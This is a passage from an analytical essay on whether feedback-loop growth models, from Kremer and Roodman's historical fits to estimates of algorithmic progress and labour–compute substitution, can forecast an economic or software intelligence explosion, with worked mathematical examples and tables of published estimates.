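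Two series that both rise faster and faster will usually correlate well, whether or not one causes the other. Kremer's comparison of regions is better evidence about whether larger populations speed up technological progress. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

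| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

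Those odds assume that no other difference between the regions mattered. Kremer mentions land quality and the date of separation as possible influences, and the ranking comes from only one world history. The model also predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if population raises growth more than six times as strongly as his regressions suggest. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate. The regional evidence therefore supports the existence of the loop but does not establish its strength.

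Kremer expected population growth to slow rather than continue to infinity. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth slows. The slowdown was already visible in his data by 1993, so the fuller model accounts for it but did not predict it.

### Adding chance to the history of output

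Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

Shocks such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome change what comes next, but a smooth curve treats each one as an error at a single date, after which history returns to its path. Roodman therefore used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics for quantities subject to continual random shocks, so that in his model a bad century leaves the next one starting from a lower level. The method also handles unevenly spaced data like his, in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart. He also hoped that including randomness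 would make an infinite economy merely possible rather than inevitable.

He fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the recorded series most probable. Then he simulated alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of the first twenty, and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others. Across all possible paths starting in 10,000 BC, the median explosion date is AD 1527. For paths starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

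Despite hopes of softening the prediction of infinite growth, the fitted model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10^69, from 2019 onwards, that no explosion ever happens. This figure should not be read as a real-world probability because, as Roodman notes, his simulations include random shocks and uncertain parameters but not uncertainty about whether the model's structure is right.

Roodman also tested the model on past data. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to earlier industrial growth. The last four observations, all since 1990, were at low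 percentiles. The model therefore underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and now overestimates it. Roodman concludes that the model is not flexible enough to accommodate the industrial revolution.

Roodman does not think the infinity discredits the whole approach. Standard growth theory produces the same acceleration if a society can invest in technology as it invests in factories. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of output. If it doubles its workers, skills and capital, output doubles. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples, and there is four times as much to invest in the next round. All the inputs then triple, and output grows ninefold, to 36. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the same simulated economy took off and then collapsed. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), he therefore treats the good fit as a sign that the human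 system is unstable, not that it is bound to keep rising.

### How much of the ancient record is data?

All these fits need figures for periods with few or no records. Kremer, like many others, took most of his from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones could use sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for later centuries, but relied on archaeology and anthropology for the time before about 200 BC. They insisted that they had not pulled numbers out of the sky, but added "Well, not often," so some of their figures may be guesses.

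Other series provide less independent confirmation than they appear to. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, the main authority on historical output, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. DeLong (1998) built his long series of world output on the population figures in Kremer's paper. For long periods he had no direct evidence of income per person, so he estimated it from a straight-line relation between income and population growth that he had found in data from roughly 1850 to 1950 (Hanson 2000). A curve fitted to his series will therefore partly recover the relation he assumed.

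Independent estimates of past population can disagree badly. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones put world population at 7 million, while the biologist Edward Deevey, whose figures Kremer reprints in an appendix, put it at 86.5 million. In Deevey's figures, population grew sixteenfold in the four millennia before that date but only by about half in the four millennia after it.

Yet Kremer's regression gives almost exactly the same slope with either set of figures, because the large modern values mostly determine it. He counts this agreement as a sign of robustness, and for the overall trend it is. A twelvefold error, spread over 10,000 years, changes the average growth rate by only 0.025 percentage points a year, and growth in the 1960s was about 2%. But between 10,000 BC and the year 1, population grew by only about 0.04% a year, so an error of that size could easily create or hide a change of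 pace in the ancient world. We can therefore conclude from the ancient data that growth is much faster now than in prehistory, but not that it accelerated smoothly in between.

Kremer responds more convincingly to a different worry, that errors in the population figures produced his result. Random errors would tend to hide the result, because an underestimate at one date makes the following growth look too fast for so small a population. If McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that would also have made the result harder to find.

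### Smooth acceleration or a few spurts?

Hanson reads the same record as a short sequence of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly exponential and much faster than the one before. Viewed over a long period, such a sequence resembles a single smoothly accelerating curve.

Roodman's run of underpredictions for the nineteenth century favours the staircase. So does one of Kremer's checks, in which he found no break at 1800 using all his data but could find one using only the data up to 1960. But Kremer argues that a single equation derived from theory is preferable to a list of special events, and that models with sharp breaks seldom predict when the breaks will come.

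That is a drawback for a forecaster, though it may reflect how the world works. If history is a smooth acceleration, the present slowdown is a departure from the trend, and forecasting a date for the explosion at least makes sense. But if growth came in spurts, steady growth like today's is normal between them, and past growth rates are little help in predicting when the next spurt will start or how fast it will be.

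### The broken loop, and whether AI could mend it

The most damaging objection to these forecasts is to their assumption that more output leads to more people. For most of history, more food did lead to more children. In the richer countries this stopped with the demographic transition, and world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. Kremer's straight line would imply growth of about 4% a year for today's population.

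Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this one change explains both why growth accelerated over 10,000 years and why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150. Under Jones's growth law, in which ideas get harder to find, growth can speed up when output determines the number of people, and so of researchers. It stays steady when the number of researchers rises at a steady rate for other reasons. This is why the far larger population of the last century did not bring ever faster growth.

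Davidson therefore trusts Roodman's curve only if more output once again leads to more minds, which he thinks stopped being true around 1880. He also found that the curve's starting growth rate is too high. Even with data up to 2019, its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, when world output had been growing at about 3.5% a year and the leading economies at about 2%. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy and doesn't separately account for recent growth.

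This matters a great deal for the date. In the fitted model, growth doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold, so the early doublings of the growth rate take longest, and the model assumes that the world has already been through some of them. Davidson made rough corrections to see the effect:

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Median year in which growth first reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 7% (the model's own prediction) | 2043 |
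| 3.5% (recent world average) | about 2075 |
| 2% (leading economies) | 2110 or later |

He does not claim that the corrected versions are better, because recent growth may be unusually slow. But the choice of starting point moves the date by decades, far outside the 16-year range Roodman gives for the explosion.

Those who still take the curves seriously reply that AI could restore the missing step, in which more output leads to more researchers, as it did in Malthusian economies. People no longer have more children when their incomes rise, but AI companies could spend extra revenue on more AI workers, and copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

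The reply is reasonable as an account of what could happen after AI can replace human researchers, but it doesn't help predict when AI will be able to. The curve describes growth while the loop is working, so using it to predict when AI will restore the loop assumes that AI has already done so. The curve's parameters also can't simply be carried over to AI. Davidson lists several things that could differ, including the resources needed to run an AI mind, how hard it is to make that mind smarter, and how willing people are to hand over their work.

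### Nordhaus looks for early signs

William Nordhaus, who had criticized World2 for lacking data, tested the idea of an economic explosion more directly. He worked out what national statistics should show if one were coming, then checked them. He circulated the work from 2015 and published it as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021). The results below come from the January 2017 draft (Nordhaus 2017).

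His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software, which technical progress makes steadily more productive. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Labour remains the bottleneck if the elasticity is below 1, but if it is above 1, production shifts towards information capital, which produces more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. In an illustrative run with an elasticity of 1.25 and technical progress of 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

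He first checked whether consumers might produce a milder acceleration by spending more of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest. Data on 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 suggested a slight shift in the opposite direction. He then applied six tests to production in the United States and defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Nordhaus's verdict |
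|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, but about a century away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The overall ratio fell slowly; information capital rose modestly | Failed |
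| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property such as software | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, revealing gains that official figures miss | No broad surge through 2014 | Failed |

For the third and fifth tests, Nordhaus estimated dates by extrapolating past trends until the share reached 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. This method would miss a later change of pace, which is the point in dispute. He also interprets the passed tests cautiously because no one fully understands why capital's share of income has risen.

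The tests are good evidence that no such process was under way in the American economy by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI research. Nordhaus's model assumes a constant pace of technical progress, so growth accelerates only through substitution, whereas in a software intelligence explosion technical progress itself accelerates. Software research at a handful of AI companies is also a small part of the economy, so a feedback loop there could run for some time before it noticeably changed any of these national figures.

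## Why can a short record leave the long run of a feedback model open?

A feedback loop in AI research should appear in records of the research itself long before it changes the national statistics that Nordhaus examined. But those records cover only a few years, and a growth law that fits them well may still be wrong about later years. A small error in the growth exponent has a larger effect the further ahead the model forecasts, some parameters can't be estimated from steady past growth, and other equations can fit the same data.

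### Small errors in the exponent

Once AI does all the research and compute is fixed, the growth law reduces to a power of A. In its simplest form:

dA/dt = A^p

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If p is 1, that rate never changes, and compounding multiplies A by 2.72 each year. The table is a worked example with illustrative values of p.

| p | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 10 years |
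|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.05 | 2.79 | 315 | about 1,050,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |

After one year, the highest and lowest paths differ by only 11%. By the tenth year, the growth rate has halved with p at 0.9 and doubled with p at 1.05, while the path with p at 1.1 has reached infinity.

The date of the singularity follows from how the growth rate, g, changes. Since g is proportional to A^(p−1), it rises by (p − 1)% whenever A rises by 1%. A itself grows at rate g, so g increases at a speed of (p − 1) × g². It follows that 1/g falls by the same amount, p − 1, every year. If g starts at g₀, then 1/g reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, after:

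years to infinity = 1 / ((p − 1) × g₀)

The time A takes to double is proportional to 1/g, so it also shrinks by a fixed amount each year. With p at 1.1, the doubling time starts at 253 days and shrinks by 25 days a year, reaching zero after ten years. With p at 1.05, it shrinks by about 13 days a year and reaches zero after twenty. The doomsday curve of 1960 follows the same formula. Its p was about 2 and its growth rate in 1960 was just under 1.5% a year, so it would reach infinity about 67 years later.

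To estimate p from such a record, an observer has to measure how fast the doubling time is shrinking. If each yearly reading of the doubling time has an error of 10%, or about 25 days, the difference between two successive readings has an error of about 36 days, which is larger than the 25-day change the observer is trying to detect. The resulting error in p is 0.14, enough to confuse a slowdown with an explosion. Readings taken five years apart would reduce the error to about 0.03, but only if p stayed the same and nothing else affected growth over those years.

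Equal errors in p, up or down, also shift the date by different amounts. If p is 1.1 ± 0.05, the singularity comes after 6.7 to 20 years. If p is 1.1 ± 0.1, it comes after five years at the earliest and may never come. An average date is meaningless when some possible values of p never produce a singularity.

### Steady growth hides the timing

These calculations assume a record of AI systems doing all the research. In the actual record, people did most of the research while staff, chips and efficiency all grew. A modeller therefore has to estimate λ and β from that record, then combine them to get p = 1 + λ − β for research done by AI.

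With R standing for research effort, the growth law is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose R grows steadily at rate g_R and A at rate g_A. Growing effort pushes the right-hand side up at a rate of λ × g_R, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down at a rate of β × g_A. For A's growth rate to stay constant, the two must cancel out:

λ × g_R = β × g_A, so g_A / g_R = λ / β = r

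Two steady trends therefore determine r but not λ or β, because any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits equally well. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate that a modeller needs at least four readings of A to determine the three constants λ, β and δ. But if both trends are perfectly steady, even forty readings cannot separate λ from β.

Real data fluctuate around their trends, which makes λ and β a little easier to tell apart. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two series, the number of observations useful for this is roughly the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². Erdil and colleagues apply this rule to American productivity and the number of American researchers from 1948 to 2014. The correlation is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are equivalent to only about three.

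They fitted the growth law to these data and estimated β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error about 0.8). Their estimate of the ratio of λ to β was much more precise, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), once they excluded fits in which more research slowed progress. They could not statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Their estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that research matters, a plausible assumption that these data support only weakly.

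In an invented AI example, efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.2, and each pair of exponents in the table fits that past exactly. AI then takes over all the research and compute stops growing. A is still tripling yearly at the handover.

| λ | β | r | p | Years from full automation to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
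| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 9 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 6 |

The dates differ because p − 1 equals λ − β, which can also be written as β × (r − 1). Substituting this into the formula gives:

years to infinity = 1 / (β × (r − 1) × g₀)

So r determines whether growth explodes, and β determines when. For a fixed r, a higher β brings the explosion forward even though it makes ideas harder to find, because it goes with a higher λ, which makes progress respond more strongly to the growing number of AI researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the same factor, β × (r − 1), governs the long-run acceleration in a richer model where AI takes over research tasks gradually. In practice even r is uncertain. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency-based version, 0.45 to 2.52, includes both slowdown and explosion.

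A break in the trends would help separate the exponents. If research effort in the example stopped growing for a year, while people still did the research, A would rise 2.6-fold with β at 0.25, 2.4-fold with β at 0.5 and 2.2-fold with β at 0.8. A modeller would need to measure efficiency to within a few per cent to tell these apart.

Breaks in the trend also make r harder to estimate, because the ratio of growth rates equals r only after growth has settled. When research effort starts to grow faster, A's growth rate takes time to adjust. At the growth rates in the example, half of this adjustment takes about two and a half years if β is 0.25, and under ten months if it is 0.8. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown especially fast since late 2022, according to Tadepalli. If β is low, a ratio measured over the years since then could understate r.

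### Equations that fit the same years

Exact values of λ and β would settle the long run only if the growth law had the right form. Ord gives a test for a singularity that applies to any equation in which the speed of progress depends on A alone. Call that speed f(A). Climbing a small further distance dA takes dA / f(A) years, so the time needed to climb all the way from a starting level A₀ is:

years to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

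If this total is finite, the equation has a singularity. For a power of A, the total is finite whenever p is above 1, and it agrees with the formula above.

When f(A) is A × log(A), the doubling times of A add up to infinity, so A is finite at every date. Under the power law with p at 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and times that shrink by a constant percentage have a finite sum. With A × log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises by a fixed amount at each doubling, so successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks research could behave like this if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, for example because they learned a little from one another's work.

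A few years of data might not distinguish the two types of growth. The next table compares the power law with p = 1.1, whose growth rate is A^0.1, to an invented alternative whose growth rate is 1 + 0.1 × ln(A). The two growth rates start out equal and at first rise equally fast.

| Years | Growth rate A^0.1 | Growth rate 1 + 0.1 × ln(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 35 | 33 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 657 |
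| 10 | infinite | about 29 million |

After three years the two values of A differ by 7%, but A reaches infinity only under the power law. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite period cannot show whether growth will end in a singularity unless the modeller knows the form of the equation. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would track how that elasticity changes.

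Ord also objects to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. Developers have to design, train and test a better model before it can help to build the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is fixed, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains become. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

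Suppose each trip adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five trips. In the continuous-time version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in the time one trip takes.

A singularity in Ord's model therefore requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough. If successive trips take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into four years. Even if each trip added only 1 to A, it would reach infinity in that time. Trips that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

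Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that directs its own work, but he expects these to run out of improvements if the model itself does not change. Loops that depend on new chip-making methods can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, continue for a time at a faster but constant rate, and then level off. Finite growth could still be a concern in practice, since progress at a constant ten times the human pace would bring a decade of advances every year.

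### How far does the curve have to hold?

Modellers can accept much of this and still defend their equations because, as Ord grants, an accelerating curve needs to hold over only part of the rise. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

The defence works well for questions about a limited range. In the first table's example, the singularity came after ten years at the earliest and never at the latest, but A reaches 1,000 after about 10 years with p at 0.9, 6.9 with p at 1, 5.8 with p at 1.05 and 5.0 with p at 1.1. The three pairs of exponents with the same r had singularities after 18, 9 and 6 years, but all reach a thousandfold gain between 3.8 and 5.3 years after full automation. Even the equation with the logarithm, which never reaches infinity, reaches 1,000 after 5.3 years.

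But the modeller then has to estimate the range over which the curve will hold, and past growth is little help with that. That range depends on how much better algorithms can become and how short the loop can get. If efficiency can improve only tenfold, the accelerating curve is almost the same as an ordinary exponential. The tenfold gain takes 2.1 years with p at 1.1, compared with 2.3 years for the exponential, where p is 1. The accelerating model's predictions are distinctive only if it holds over a wide range, most of which lies beyond the data used to fit it.

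### When predictions are firmer than parameters

A model can predict well even when its parameters are poorly known. Biologists often build models with dozens of parameters that they cannot measure directly. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) calculated how much the output of 17 such models changes when the parameters change slightly. In every model, some combinations of parameters, which they call "stiff", had a strong effect on the output, while others, which they call "sloppy", had almost none. In all but one of the models, the parameters could move more than a thousand times as far along the sloppiest combination as along the stiffest for the same change in output.

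A model of how cells respond to growth signals shows why this can help a forecaster. Earlier researchers had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, which left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions of how cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions depended on the stiff combinations, which the fit had constrained well. Similarly, *Bayesian modeling reveals metabolite‐dependent ultrasensitivity in the cyanobacterial circadian clock* reports that, in a model of the bacteria's daily clock, the data constrained the binding strength of certain molecules better than the separate rates at which they attach and detach. Binding strength depends on the ratio of those two rates, much as r is the ratio of λ to β.

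This success came from fitting all the parameters together. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that measuring each one separately gives good predictions only if the measurements are precise and complete, because a single poor measurement can distort a stiff combination. Modellers who take each parameter of a takeoff model from a different source run the same risk. For instance, drawing λ and β independently in a simulation lets their ratio vary more than the historical trends allow.

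A model with poorly determined parameters can still predict well when the prediction depends on the same combinations of parameters that the data constrain. In the invented example with r at 1.2, steady growth determines r but not β. As long as people do the research and their effort keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, every pair of exponents with that r gives the same forecast, that efficiency will keep tripling. Under full automation with fixed compute, however, the pace of growth depends on β, which had no visible effect while the trends were steady. Constraining the right combinations also doesn't settle doubts about a model's structure, which Gutenkunst and colleagues set aside.

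The date of a singularity is especially hard to estimate from data, as in work on stock-market crashes. Some researchers have tried to predict crashes by fitting prices with a curve that oscillates as it rises ever faster towards a singularity at the date of the crash. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) fitted this curve to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index for the 834 days before the crash of 1987. The date of the singularity was among the least constrained of the curve's seven parameters. Large changes in it barely affected the quality of the fit when the oscillations were slightly adjusted.

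They then tested the method under favorable conditions, on 1,000 artificial price series generated from the curve itself with noise similar to the real market's. The average estimate across all the series converged on the true date about 60 trading days before the crash. For any single series, however, the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining until the crash, so a 95% interval ran from the present to twice the time remaining. If the true singularity were ten years away, the same proportional error would give a range from now to twenty years ahead.

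That proportion depends on the noise in share prices, and measurements of AI progress may be more or less noisy. The oscillations do not seem to be the cause. When Brée and colleagues removed them and fitted only the accelerating part to real prices, the date was slightly less precise. A forecaster of AI takeoff also has only one history to fit, so cannot average over a thousand.

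## What data are the compute, labour and capability parameters estimated from?

Even perfect records of steady growth would not be enough to predict long-run growth, and the records of AI research are far from perfect. Companies keep many of the most useful figures private, so researchers estimate them from published models, company accounts, job advertisements and surveys, or substitute figures from fields with better data.

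### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, release date and performance across many systems. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

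Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put the gain at about 3.6-fold a year for the whole of training, with an interval from 2 to 37. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% probability that the figure is between 2 and 50. He includes post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions, which earlier estimates did not fully capture. But he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. One of his papers assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any date, and Parker Whitfill pointed out that if they did not, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

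In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs side by side, with and without particular innovations. They found gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.2-fold at the scale of the largest models.

The parameter r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it varies in proportion to the estimate of efficiency growth. If research effort triples every year, r is log(1.5) / log(3) = 0.37 for the lowest estimate, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency per year, and log(10) / log(3) = 2.1 for the highest, a tenfold gain.

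| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | r if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 0.90 (0.53–1.7) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.6 (2–37) | 1.2 (0.6–3.3) |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 2.1 (0.6–3.6) |

Gundlach and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about what the other estimates measure. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger, so some innovations are worth more at larger scale. Of the 6,930-fold gain that the researchers accounted for between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help equally at every scale.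 Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from running a few good designs on more and more compute. That source of gains would end in a software intelligence explosion, because compute stays fixed.

This evidence also depends on a large extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations and the researchers extended the results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have looked for designs that help at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different designs. Ho suspects that better training data, which the experiments left out, accounts for most of the gains that people credit to algorithms.

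The growth of research effort is also uncertain, and Tadepalli collects several figures for it. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or about 3.2-fold if compute for experiments is counted as well. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If efficiency triples yearly, r is 1.3 using OpenAI's staff growth, 0.96 using its growth in staff and compute, and 5.3 using sector-wide staff growth. The sector-wide figure is relevant if companies learn mostly from one another, and the company figures are relevant if they learn mostly from their own work.

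AI labour has also recently started to count. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calibration because they think its share of spending is still small and their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

### Chess, vision and language as stand-ins

Researchers have also estimated r for particular fields by pairing data on efficiency with data on the research behind it. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues used the testing records of Stockfish, a free chess program, and its developers' data on how many rating points a faster computer adds. With the developers' data, better play can be expressed as an equivalent saving in compute.

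Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast efficiency doubles in several areas of software with how fast research inputs grow. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, relies on data from computer vision, the recognition of objects in images. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) gives separate figures for vision and language models. The table follows Tadepalli's compilation.

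| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The chess range is Tadepalli's own calculation from a standard error of 0.15. It is the narrowest in the table, but chess is the field furthest from frontier AI research. A chess program has one clear measure of success, and its developers can test a change by having it play many games. Testing whether a new way of training language models works at full scale may require a very large training run.

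Language models are the closest match, and theirs is the only interval wholly above 1. This is not strong evidence for an explosion, because the efficiency series behind such estimates have the problems of scale and data quality that Ho describes. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. The estimates could also be too low. Eth and Davidson think that some of them assume too little software progress, at threefold a year, and assuming tenfold instead would roughly double r.

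### Can research labour replace compute?

These estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity. When compute stays fixed, the value of abundant AI labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

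The number comes from the usual formula, in which unlimited labour raises research effort by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) if labour and compute start with equal weights and σ is below 1. This factor is 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when it is 0.83 and 512 when it is 0.9. Small errors in σ therefore change the factor greatly when σ is close to 1, and the post quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of σ.

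Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, offered a first one. Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the strength of that response reveals σ:

log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

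The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Nearly every input involved some guesswork. Headcounts came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

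Whitfill and Wu's weakest data were on research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

With these data they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even while each unit of compute gets cheaper. In this version σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

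The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a hypothetical company responds by using 400 times as much of it per researcher. If the input is compute, σ is log(400) / log(10), or about 2.6. But suppose the input is full-size experiments, and the company's largest models have also grown 400-fold. Each experiment then costs 40 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher still gets the same number of them. The company has not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

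Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with total compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

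They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. In the last row, however, the estimate with total compute is below 1, which puts it on the other side of their theory's threshold. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because a σ of 0.89 with equal weights still allows research effort to rise about 300-fold.

The assumption of a fixed third is a bigger problem. It makes research compute rise in proportion to training compute, so the number of frontier experiments that a company can run never changes in the data. Once the second version adjusts for training compute, only headcount varies on the left-hand side of the equation. Its estimate of σ therefore reflects how headcount moved with prices and contains no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training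 compute has changed over time.

Even the ratio of research compute to training compute for OpenAI in 2024 is disputed. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 10% of the company's research and development compute that year and experiments took the other 90%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the size of the error changed from year to year.

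They list further reasons for caution, including the small number of companies and the possibility that another factor, such as more productive researchers, raised both wages and compute use. A check that used local wage levels to get around the second problem gave similar results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

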